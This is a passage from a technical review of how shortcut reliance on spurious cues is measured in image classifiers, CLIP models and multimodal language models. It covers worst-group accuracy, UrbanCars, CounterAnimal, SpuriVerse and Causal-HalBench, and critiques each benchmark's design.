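Earlier methods of this kind guarded against every distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues argue that this can prepare a model for implausible conditions, whereas using groups limits the method to changes that somebody has reason to expect. But the guarantee then covers only the defined groups, and it assumes that the pictures within each group stay similar. The minimax rule also doesn't account for how likely each mix of groups is, so it can lower accuracy on common pictures to raise it on a group that rarely appears.

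Their experiments with CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, show that high average accuracy can hide low accuracy in one group. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.9%) show blond men. An ordinary network reached at least 99.9% accuracy in every group of the training images. On new images, it scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% in its worst group.

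Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which trains a network to minimise the loss of the worst group, also had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% at first. The network had memorised the training images, so almost no loss remained to reduce in any training group. Group DRO helped only when Sagawa and colleagues prevented this memorisation. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with a strong penalty on large weights and to 88.3% when they stopped training early. Average accuracy fell slightly, to 93.5% and 91.8% respectively.

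### What a high average guarantees

A simple bound connects average and worst-group accuracy. If a model's overall error rate is e and a group makes up a share w of the test, the errors in that group can't outnumber all the errors:

acc_g ≥ 1 − e / w

An average accuracy of 95% guarantees at least 80% in every group if there are four equal groups, but only 60% if there are eight. A group that makes up less than 5% of the test, such as CelebA's blond men, could have 0% accuracy without bringing the average below 95%.

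Group-balanced accuracy is a better guide than the ordinary average. Across the models that Yang and colleagues trained for *Change is Hard*, it rose and fell with worst-group accuracy.

The average-to-worst gap has a different weakness, because it ignores how high the two accuracies are. On CelebA, group DRO with the weight penalty has a gap of 6.8 points. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a CLIP model on the same task without further training. The model scored 80.5% on average and 74.0% in its worst group, a gap of 6.5 points. By this measure it looks slightly better than the group DRO network, although the CLIP model's accuracies are both about 13 points lower.

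### How better recall can lower precision

Training a model to find more objects in a rare group can cause many false alarms elsewhere. Here is an invented surfboard test before and after extra training.

| Group | Pictures | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board with beach | 950 | 930 | 930 |
| Board without beach | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| No board, with beach | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
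| No board, without beach | 8,000 | 7,950 | 7,760 |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 40% to 90% because the model now detects 45 of the 50 boards away from the beach. But it also produces 190 more false positives, so the precision of its "yes" answers falls from 90.5% (950 of 1,050) to 77.1% (975 of 1,265), and average accuracy falls from 98.5% to 96.9%.

The model depends less on the beach than before. The perception gap shrinks from 58 points to 8, and the hallucination gap from about 4 points to 2. Lower precision makes the "yes" answers less reliable for anyone who acts on them, but here it isn't evidence of a stronger shortcut.

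The size of this drop in precision depends on how common each group is. If the four groups were equally large, the same rates would lower precision only from 96.1% to 95.9%. A balanced test makes worst-group accuracy easier to measure, but it can hide false alarms that the model would produce in ordinary use.

### The trade-off in *Change is Hard*

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. They trained over 10,000 models, all ordinary classifiers rather than multimodal models. On several datasets, worst-group accuracy had a strong negative relation with worst-case precision. Models with better worst-group accuracy also tended to have higher calibration error.

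Their detailed results show that the trade-off isn't universal, although they called it fundamental. This table compares ordinary training with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on data balanced by group. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on the decision threshold.

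| | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary training | 62.6% | 76.4% | 3.3% | 98.4% |
| CelebA, DFR | 90.4% | 63.2% | 8.9% | 97.9% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 69.1% | 60.7% | 12.9% | 91.0% |
| Waterbirds, DFR | 91.0% | 77.5% | 7.1% | 97.4% |

The ordinary network does better on CelebA here than in the earlier experiments partly because Yang and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy.

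On CelebA, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points but lowered precision by 13. On Waterbirds, it improved both, along with calibration. Group DRO produced the same pattern on each dataset. DFR hardly changed AUROC on CelebA, meaning the network's scores separated blond from dark hair about as well as before, so most of the gain probably came from predicting "blond" more often. About 85% of the people in CelebA aren't blond, so even a small rise in the false-positive rate lowers precision considerably. On Waterbirds, AUROC improved, meaning the scores separated the birds better, which allows recall and precision to rise together.

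Reporting precision alongside worst-group accuracy helps show how a model improved. If precision falls while AUROC stays level, the model may only have moved its decision threshold.

### Worst-class accuracy when nobody has labelled the cue

Researchers can calculate worst-class accuracy from the correct answers alone, without labels for the cues. Yang and colleagues tested whether it could replace worst-group accuracy for deciding when to stop training. On average over the 12 datasets, stopping at the best worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 2.4 points lower than the best possible choice. The gap was 10.2 points when stopping at the best overall accuracy and 17.9 points at the lowest calibration error. On one set of chest X-rays, the gap was 0.4 points for worst-class accuracy and 30.9 for overall accuracy.

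These results concern trained classifiers whose rare groups often belonged to a rare class, so they don't show that worst-class accuracy can detect every shortcut. For example, it would still miss the shortcut in model C.

When a dataset has many classes, accuracy on the worst one is little guide to accuracy on the rest. In *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023) therefore also used worst-k accuracy, the mean of the k lowest class accuracies. They tested CLIP on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When the prompts were just the category names, a mid-sized CLIP model scored 64.1% overall but 0% in ten categories.

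Better prompts raised the overall score without reliably helping the worst categories. With "a photo of a …", the model scored 66.8% overall and 3.2% on its ten worst categories. Averaging over many prompt templates raised the overall score to 68.2% but lowered the worst-ten score to 1.2%. These figures don't show why a category scores poorly, since a score of 0% can result from a shortcut, an ambiguous category name, or a visual resemblance to another category.

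### Does a better overall score mean less reliance on shortcuts?

People often choose a contrastive model by its ImageNet accuracy, assuming that a more accurate model is also more robust. Sarridis and colleagues tested this assumption in a survey of 194 models from 16 families, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They measured worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which has one cue, and on UrbanCars, which has two. The UrbanCars task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the cues are the background and an object beside the car.

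The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy was 0.68 on CelebA but only 0.27 on UrbanCars. A correlation of 1 means both measures rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can therefore have very different worst-group accuracy on a dataset with two cues, such as UrbanCars.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
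|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, largest version | 85.0% | 85.8% | 73.6% |
| SigLIP | 83.1% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| CLIP on MetaCLIP2 data, larger version | 83.0% | 86.0% | 31.2% |
| CLIP on MetaCLIP2 data, smaller version | 82.3% | 84.4% | 76.8% |

All four models score well on ImageNet and CelebA. On UrbanCars, the larger MetaCLIP2 model scores 46 points below the smaller one, which used the same training data and image resolution. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so a score of 31.2% means something systematically pushes the model toward the wrong answer in that group. The two cues could be the cause, but so could a general bias toward one type of car.

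In general, larger models were not reliably more robust. Sarridis and colleagues compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA it did worse in 16, and the average change was −0.6 points. On UrbanCars the average change was −4.2 points, but the larger model did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13. The UrbanCars results support the view that size alone doesn't make a model robust to two cues, but they are weaker evidence that size does harm, because a few very large drops account for much of the average.

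The evidence on data curation is also mixed. Sarridis and colleagues compare models trained on two datasets of about two billion pairs each and attribute a 25-point difference in UrbanCars worst-group accuracy to curation alone. But they average over different models for each dataset, so architecture may explain part of the difference. Other comparisons in the same survey show no benefit on UrbanCars. Models trained on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B and on DataComp-1B, a filtered set from the same source, both averaged 62.0%, although the DataComp-1B models did much better on ImageNet (77.3% against 54.0%) and CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%). Among models trained on 400 million pairs, those using the curated MetaCLIP set averaged 47.5% on UrbanCars, while those using the loosely filtered LAION set averaged 60.3%. Some curation methods may help on UrbanCars, but knowing only that a dataset was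 curated is not enough to predict the result.

Fine visual detail also seems to matter. In seven matched pairs, increasing the encoder's image patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points but raised it on CelebA by 1.6 points.

The survey covers only two binary tasks, and one of them, UrbanCars, uses composite images. It includes no multimodal language models and no contrastive model above 3.6 billion parameters. The results also depend on the prompts. The UrbanCars prompts use words such as "sedan" and "pickup" because "urban" and "country" might match the background. When the tests were repeated with 80 prompt templates, the correlation between UrbanCars worst-group accuracy and model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation with the amount of training data rose from 0.41 to 0.49, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

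Prompts can have a much larger effect on a single model. Ye and colleagues developed a method that picks, for each image, the prompt templates with the largest difference between the highest and lowest class scores. It raised the Waterbirds worst-group accuracy of one CLIP model from 27.5% to 46.0% without changing the model. Worst-group accuracy therefore measures a contrastive model together with its prompts.

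Of the five contrastive models the same study tested on Waterbirds with standard prompts, ALIGN had the lowest average accuracy (72.3%) but the highest worst-group accuracy (50.0%). AltCLIP had the highest average accuracy (90.3%) but reached only 37.2% in its worst group.

### Two cues need three gaps

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars because earlier work usually assumed that the training data contained only one shortcut. Each image combines a car, a background and another object, such as a traffic light for the city or a cow for the country. The training set has 4,000 images of each type of car, according to the paper's supplement.

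Each cue agrees with the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other cue. Both cues therefore agree with the car in about 90% of images, and exactly one disagrees in about 9.5%. Both disagree in 0.25%, or roughly 20 of the 8,000 images.

A single comparison can't separate the effects of the two cues, so the benchmark uses three:

Background gap = accuracy when only the background conflicts − accuracy on the usual mix

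Object gap = accuracy when only the object conflicts − accuracy on the usual mix

Combined gap = accuracy when both conflict − accuracy on the usual mix

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) measured these gaps for an ordinary network trained on UrbanCars. The background gap was −8.3 points, the object gap −10.1 and the combined gap −61.4. Testing the cues one at a time and adding the results would suggest a combined gap of only about −18 points. When only one cue conflicts with the car, the other still supports the right answer, but when both do, the car's own features have to outweigh them.

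Alavi's theory treats each piece of evidence as a weighted vote. In one version, evidence that agrees with the label a fraction r of the time has a vote of ln(r / (1 − r)). Suppose the car's appearance alone is 90% reliable and each cue is 95% reliable. The appearance then has a vote of 2.2, and each cue has a vote of 2.9. The model is right if the total is positive.

| Picture | Total with both cues | Total after removing reliance on the background |
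|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the car | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Only the background conflicts | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Only the object conflicts | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Both conflict | −3.7 | −0.7 |

At first the model fails only when both cues conflict. After a repair that makes it ignore the background, it also fails when only the object conflicts, because the background no longer helps outweigh the object. In general, removing a cue makes a group fail if the group's total was positive but no larger than that cue's contribution. The lowest total still rises from −3.7 to −0.7. Alavi proved that in this simplified model, worst-group accuracy never falls as a repair covers more cues, even though individual groups can get worse.

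### When one repair makes another shortcut worse

Li and colleagues found this problem on UrbanCars and ImageNet and named it after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They describe it as increased reliance on the remaining shortcuts, but Alavi explains it slightly differently. In the worked example, the object's vote is 2.9 both before and after the repair, and its effect on accuracy grows only because the background no longer compensates for it. A wider object gap therefore doesn't prove that the model has given the object more weight.

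Just Train Twice (JTT) is a repair method that trains a network once, finds the examples it got wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. In Alavi's tests on UrbanCars, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2% and closed the background gap, but widened the object gap from −10.1 to −16.4 points. Worst-group accuracy alone would show a large improvement but not the wider object gap.

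Alavi found the same effect in photographs of birds with two cues, a background and a watermark. Training the network to ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Training it to ignore the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% in the first case and to 85.8% in the second, and reached 98.2% when the network ignored both cues.

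The theory doesn't capture every effect. In a test with four artificial cues, covering more cues lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average in groups where the repair already covered every misleading cue, although the theory predicted no change there. The network sometimes misread the animal itself, and the cues that still agreed with the label had been correcting its predictions. Another complication appears in *MiMu* (2025), a study of shortcut repair in transformer models, where performance with a strong and a weak shortcut together sometimes fell between the results for each one alone. The weak shortcut may have made the model rely less on the strong one.

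Several cues can also hide one another. Alavi trained networks with eight artificial cues and changed one cue at a time. In three of five training runs, a test that counted changed answers detected no shortcut, because the other seven cues outweighed the changed one and too few answers changed. A test that measured changes in the model's scores found all eight.

Sarridis and colleagues also broke down their contrastive models' UrbanCars results by type of conflict. The rank correlation of accuracy with model size falls as the cues become less helpful, while its correlation with the amount of training data stays fairly steady.

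| Pictures | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models mainly get better at using context, which helps when the context is right. Comparing backgrounds alone would have missed most of this pattern, because the correlation hardly falls until the object conflicts.

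UrbanCars images are artificial, but their separate layers allow precise comparisons. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of when image classifiers use visual cues, replaces only the background and leaves the car and object in place. It can also change both the background and the object in the same picture. The test set has 1,000 images, or about 125 per group if the eight groups are equal, so chance can noticeably affect the lowest group score.

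Even eight group accuracies cover only the labelled cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to use an unknown one. Good results in every group are evidence that a model avoids the labelled cues, but it may still rely on an unlabelled cue instead of the car.

### A test based on CLIP's own cues

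The choice of cues can also favour one kind of model over another. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) points out that researchers had usually built their tests around cues that mislead classifiers trained on ImageNet. CLIP might therefore do well on these tests while relying just as heavily on other spurious cues.

Their alternative, CounterAnimal, targets the cues of CLIP models. According to *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the dataset, it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, an application for recording wildlife. One set shows each animal in a typical habitat and the other shows it against a less usual background, such as a polar bear on grass. The main measure is the difference in accuracy:

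CounterAnimal gap = accuracy on common backgrounds − accuracy on uncommon backgrounds

Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models with different architectures and training data all did worse on the uncommon backgrounds, while ImageNet classifiers were much less affected. They also argued mathematically that CLIP's training objective gives no extra protection against spurious cues. Larger models and better training data still helped.

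CounterAnimal was built around CLIP's weaknesses, so it can favour ImageNet classifiers, just as the older tests could favour CLIP. Its results therefore don't show that ImageNet classifiers are more robust in general. A fair comparison needs cues that mislead each kind of model. The CounterAnimal gap also covers only recognition of animals that are present, not how often a model reports a polar bear in a snowy scene without one.

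*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports gaps of more than 5 points for every CLIP model from the original study. When the backgrounds were removed, the gaps for two of the models stayed at about 10 and 6 points, so differences in the background can't be their only cause.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) identifies other likely causes by hiding parts of each image and measuring how CLIP's answer changes. The two sets of photographs also differ in viewpoint and in the apparent size of the animal, and some animals are easy to confuse with similar ones. The paper introduces COVAR, a benchmark that varies these factors systematically, and tests 18 versions of CLIP on it.

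Natural photographs are closer to the images a model processes in real use than UrbanCars images, which have cars pasted onto backgrounds, but they give researchers less control over what differs between images. A performance gap between two sets of different photographs is therefore weaker evidence that the model relies on the background than a gap between two versions of the same picture.

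## How are shortcuts found and tested in models that answer questions about images?

To calculate accuracy by group, researchers have to know which images contain the cue. In CelebA, annotators recorded many attributes of every face, so it is easy to pick out the blond men. Nobody has labelled the cues in the web-scale data used to train multimodal language models, and *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that labelling them would be impractical. Training a new classifier on a skewed dataset such as Waterbirds doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't show what an existing model has learned.

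Researchers therefore have to find the groups or create them. SpurLens uses GPT-4 to propose cues, then ranks ordinary photographs by those cues to find the groups. Other methods start from a model's mistakes, edited photographs, or features shared by the images a model ranks highest.

### Images that CLIP gets wrong

*MM-SpuBench* uses images that misled CLIP, whose encoder many open multimodal models reuse. The images come from ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects, and from harder variants of ImageNet that include sketches and artificially corrupted pictures. The researchers kept an image if the right category was outside CLIP's top k guesses but within its top l. The first condition selects CLIP's mistakes, and the second removes images so unclear or badly labelled that CLIP ranks the right category far down the list. For the ObjectNet questions, k was 5 and l was 10, so the right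 category ranked between sixth and tenth.

GPT-4 then listed up to five attributes of the right category and up to five of the categories that CLIP had wrongly preferred. GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, assigned each image one or two of nine cue types and wrote a multiple-choice question with four options. Each question refers to the object by its position and by misleading attributes instead of naming it, and only one option correctly describes the object. The benchmark has 2,400 of these questions.

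| Cue type | Example of a mistake | GPT-4V | Claude 3 Opus | LLaVA-1.6 (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Missing an animal in a city | 83.6% | 80.4% | 52.0% |
| Texture and noise | Misreading a fruit with an altered surface | 82.4% | 76.1% | 50.2% |
| Co-occurring objects | Calling any room with a microwave a kitchen | 85.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Relative size | Taking a toy car in close-up for a real one | 67.6% | 64.8% | 38.0% |
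| Colour | Missing a green or brown banana | 72.7% | 66.7% | 48.0% |
| Orientation | Missing a face that isn't upright | 81.4% | 82.9% | 41.4% |
| Lighting and shadows | Misreading an object in unusual light | 84.9% | 83.0% | 64.2% |
| Perspective | Missing a car seen from above | 70.4% | 70.4% | 39.5% |
| Shape | Taking a deformed fruit for another kind | 73.4% | 67.8% | 45.2% |
| **All questions** | | 80.9% | 77.2% | 50.1% |

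Relative size and perspective are hard for all three models. The researchers also say that models do well on colour, but all three score below their own average on it. Some types have few questions (about 53 on lighting and 70 on orientation, judging from the published percentages), so a difference of a few points between those types means little.

The test has no matching pictures without the cue, so a low score may only mean that some objects, such as cars seen from above, are harder to recognise. Another problem, raised by Yang, Lee and colleagues, is that a model might recognise an object from its core features and still choose an option that describes a spurious one.

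The results also complicate the benchmark's theory that biases spread from the image encoder to the rest of the model. LLaVA-1.6 scored 32.6% with a 7-billion-parameter language model, 50.1% with 13 billion and 74.7% with 34 billion. All three versions use CLIP to encode images, so most of that difference probably comes from the language model.

When the researchers told six commercial models the type of cue and asked them to reason step by step, three improved and three got worse. Claude 3 Opus gained 4.5 points, but Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 10. The researchers conclude that information about cues helps, but it helped only some models.

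### Cues behind GPT-4o's errors

Yang, Lee and colleagues built the SpuriVerse benchmark by starting with models' wrong answers to ordinary questions and working back to the misleading cue behind them. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the umbrella could lead a model to say it is raining.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collect questions from four existing benchmarks | 55,911 |
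| Keep those that GPT-4o answers wrongly | 11,225 |
| Keep those where GPT-4o attributes the error to a spurious cue | 1,717 |
| Keep those where human reviewers agree | 194 |
| Keep those where generated pictures confirm the cue's effect | 124 |

The human reviewers rejected almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's explanations. One reason may be the prompt, which included the statement that "the error is most likely due to spurious correlation" and an instruction to give the two most likely cues.

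To confirm each remaining cue, GPT-4o wrote two one-sentence descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. For the umbrella question, both scenes are sunny. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) was at least 30 points more accurate without the cue.

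With only ten pictures per set, some cues could pass by luck. Suppose a cue has no effect and a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly for each picture in either set. The model would show a gap of 30 points or more in the required direction about 11% of the time. If three such models erred independently, at least one would show that gap about 30% of the time. Of the 194 candidates, 124 passed, and on these assumptions luck could account for up to about 30 of those passes.

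For each cue, the final benchmark contains the original question and picture, called the anchor, and the ten generated pictures that include the cue. The comparison set is a random sample of 1,240 questions from the same four source benchmarks. Guessing would score 40.7% on average, which implies that many questions have fewer than four options.

| Model | Anchors | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
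|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1% | 43.3% | 78.9% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |

All 15 models in the study scored below chance on the anchors, which are questions that a strong model had already failed. The models scored 40 to 65 points higher on ordinary questions, but this gap doesn't measure the cue's effect, because the anchors would be harder than a random sample even without a cue. Comparing scores on the generated pictures with and without the cue would be more informative, but the published results don't include scores for the pictures without it.

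SpuriVerse also covers only half of the usual four groups. It has sunny scenes with an umbrella, and the researchers generated sunny scenes without one, but it has no matching rainy scenes. A model that always answered "sunny" would therefore get every umbrella picture right.

### Why the model that supplied the errors scores lowest

A test built from one model's errors is unfair to that model. Suppose models P and Q each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 120 of their 200 errors are on the same questions. On a test made of the 200 questions P got wrong, P scores 0% if it repeats its answers, while Q scores 40% because it answered 80 of them correctly. A test made of Q's errors would reverse the result, although the two models are equally accurate on the full set.

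GPT-4o's low score on the anchors is therefore largely a result of how the researchers chose them. The score would be zero if the model always gave the same answer to the same question. GPT-4o comes last of the 15 models on the anchors but third on the generated pictures, behind o4-mini and o3. The scores of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on the generated pictures are probably too low as well, because the researchers used these three models' failures on those pictures to decide which cues to keep.

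The other models' anchor scores are more informative. A model whose errors were unrelated to GPT-4o's would score about as well on the anchors as on ordinary questions, and a model that guessed would score 40.7%. Scores of 19% to 35% mean that many models choose the same wrong options. The shared cue is a likely explanation, but wrong answer keys would have the same effect, and selecting questions that GPT-4o got wrong also selects questions with wrong keys. The human review should have removed most of those, but it had only two reviewers, both members of the research team.

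Small differences between models are also unreliable because changes in set-up can evidently move a score by 10 points or more. In the June 2025 preprint of *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Llama-3.2 (11B) scored 37.9% on the anchors and LLaVA-1.6 scored 15.3%. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they scored 25.3% and 29.7%, which reverses their order. The conference version also gives Llama's anchor score as 35.5% in its prompting experiment.

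### Do warnings and further training help?

Yang, Lee and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the other, they warned the model that the image might contain spurious features, and asked it to describe them and then answer without relying on them.

| Model and prompt | Anchors | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
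| GPT-4o, plain | 16.1% | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 25.0% | 48.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o, warning | 41.9% | 58.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2 (11B), plain | 35.5% | 29.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.2 (11B), step by step | 33.1% | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.2 (11B), warning | 50.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B), plain | 37.9% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B), step by step | 37.9% | 48.8% | 74.7% |
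| Qwen2.5-VL (7B), warning | 51.6% | 56.9% | 72.2% |

The warning worked better than similar prompts did in the SpurLens tests, where the main effect was that models missed fewer objects but reported more that weren't there. It raised anchor accuracy by 14 to 26 points and changed accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than two points. But the most obvious answer to a SpuriVerse question is always wrong, so any prompt that steers a model away from the obvious answer will raise the score. Even with the warning, the best model got only about half of the anchors right.

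Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) had a much larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned two models on some of the cues and tested them on others, using five splits with about 25 cues in each test set.

| Training data | Llama, anchors | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, anchors | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
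| Anchors | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on the generated pictures raised accuracy on new cues to about 80%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned to ignore misleading cues in general, and that their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had come partly from shortcuts.

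Another possible explanation is that the models learned to reject whatever the most prominent cue suggested, because that cue pointed to a wrong answer in every generated training picture. This rule would also work for new cues, but it would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing in ordinary questions makes the rule less useful, and doing so shrank the gains, but about 30 points remained for each model. Both explanations may therefore be partly right. Adding pictures of umbrellas in the rain would help to distinguish them, because a model that rejects the cue would get those wrong.

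### Replacing one object in a photograph

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more control in *Causal-HalBench* because they edited real photographs instead of generating whole scenes. In their example, they replaced a person on skis with a bear, so the skis remain but without the person usually seen with skis.

One test set contains 1,387 edited versions of 757 photographs from COCO, with 9,709 yes-or-no questions. Each edit replaces one object and keeps another. Gemini picked the replacement from a list of objects that rarely appear with the kept object, and wrote a description of the new scene. A segmentation model outlined the old object, and an image generator painted the new one into a slightly enlarged version of that outline. Poor results were then discarded by hand.

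The questions concern the kept object (the skis), the inserted object (the bear), or an absent object that often accompanies the one they removed, such as a snowboard. There are three metrics:

Contextual accuracy change (CAC) = accuracy on the kept object before the edit − accuracy after it

Absent accuracy change (AAC) = accuracy on the absent object after the edit − accuracy before it

Counterfactual hallucination rate (CHR) = share of inserted objects that the model fails to report

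If the person is the cue, CAC is the perception gap and AAC is the hallucination gap. Both gaps come from the same edits, which avoids SpurLens's problem of choosing a different cue for each. CHR's name is confusing because a model that overlooks the bear has missed an object rather than invented one.

In this table, the second column gives the share of kept objects that each model missed in the original photographs.

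| Model | Missed before the edit | CAC | AAC | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 9.1% | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 17.2% | 3.6 | 0.2 | 14.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 9.0% | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 10.2% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 14.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.1% | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 18.2% | 3.8 | 0.3 | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4% |
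| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.1% | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4% |

Both gaps are positive for every model, as expected if they all use the usual companion as a cue. With a matched cue, opposite changes in MiniCPM's errors nearly cancel. After the edit, it finds fewer of the objects that are there (86.6%, down from 89.8%) but rejects more of those that aren't (80.9%, up from 78.1%), so its accuracy falls by only 0.2 points if both kinds of question count equally.

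CHR is harder to interpret because it doesn't compare results with those for the same object in its usual setting. Xu and colleagues say that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL can be markedly more susceptible to spurious correlations. But Qwen2.5-VL misses 30.0% of ordinary objects in unedited photographs, slightly more than it misses among the inserted ones, and it has the smallest CAC in the table. These figures suggest that it may be generally cautious about answering "yes". InternVL2.5 gives more reason for concern, since it misses 29.3% of the inserted objects but only 11.1% of the ordinary ones.

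Comparing Causal-HalBench with POPE shows how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. The seven open models score between 85.9% and 88.7% on POPE. InternVL2.5 scores highest on POPE but has the lowest accuracy on Causal-HalBench, at 78.8%. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks across the seven models is close to zero, although Xu and colleagues describe their trends as consistent.

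The models also made more mistakes when they described edited pictures freely. CHAIR, an older metric, counts objects that a description mentions but the picture doesn't contain. LLaVA-NeXT mentioned at least one such object in 29.0% of its descriptions overall and in 38.8% of its descriptions of edited pictures. All seven open models showed a similar difference.

Xu and colleagues treat the change in accuracy as a causal effect of breaking the usual association. But replacing the person with a bear may also distract the model, and the edit can leave visible flaws or damage the skis. The researchers acknowledge these risks and used CLIP to check that the edited area resembled the new object more than the old one. This check doesn't show whether the skis were damaged. A useful control would replace the person with another person by the same method. If accuracy on the skis still fell, part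 of CAC would come from the editing itself.

### Searching for associations that nobody suspected

Causal-HalBench tests only cues that are objects in COCO's list of categories. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for a wider range of cues by having a captioning model describe each picture. The method examines contrastive models such as CLIP, not models that answer questions, but it can suggest cues to test in systems that reuse a contrastive encoder.

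They take a large set of images of one thing, such as a person or a television. A captioning model describes each image, a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the caption, and a clustering step merges terms with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television". In the second stage, the model under examination ranks all the images by how well they match a query. For each term e, the researchers compare how often it occurs in the k top-ranked images and in the full set:

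Δ(e) = share of the top k images with e − share of all images with e

They resample the images 1,000 times and report a term if the 95% interval for Δ excludes zero. In most analyses, the shift must also be at least five points. Every image in the set shows the thing in question, so a large shift means something else about the images affects their ranking.

The captioning model can have biases of its own. Suppose it mentions a feature in a share α of the pictures that contain it and in a share β of those that don't. The expected result is then:

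Observed Δ = (α − β) × true Δ

If smiles appear in 40% of the top images and 25% of all images, the true shift is 15 points. A captioning model that mentions 70% of real smiles and invents one in 10% of the other images would produce a shift of 9 points. This shift is too small but in the right direction, as it will be on average whenever the model mentions real smiles at a higher rate (α) than it invents absent ones (β).

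This argument depends on the captioning model making errors at the same rate in the top images as in the rest. If the model tends to wrongly mention paddles when a picture contains water, and the top images for "surfboard" contain more water than the others, paddles will seem over-represented even if they are equally common in both sets. Using several captioning models, as Parent and colleagues did in some tests, helps only if the models don't share this bias.

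The formal guarantee for a finite sample is also weak. It applies only if the expected observed shift is larger than √(½ × (1/k + 1/n) × ln(4/δ)), where n is the number of images, k is the number of top-ranked images and δ is the accepted risk of error. With 2,000 images, the top 100 and a 5% risk, the threshold is about 15 points. Resampling can support smaller shifts, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

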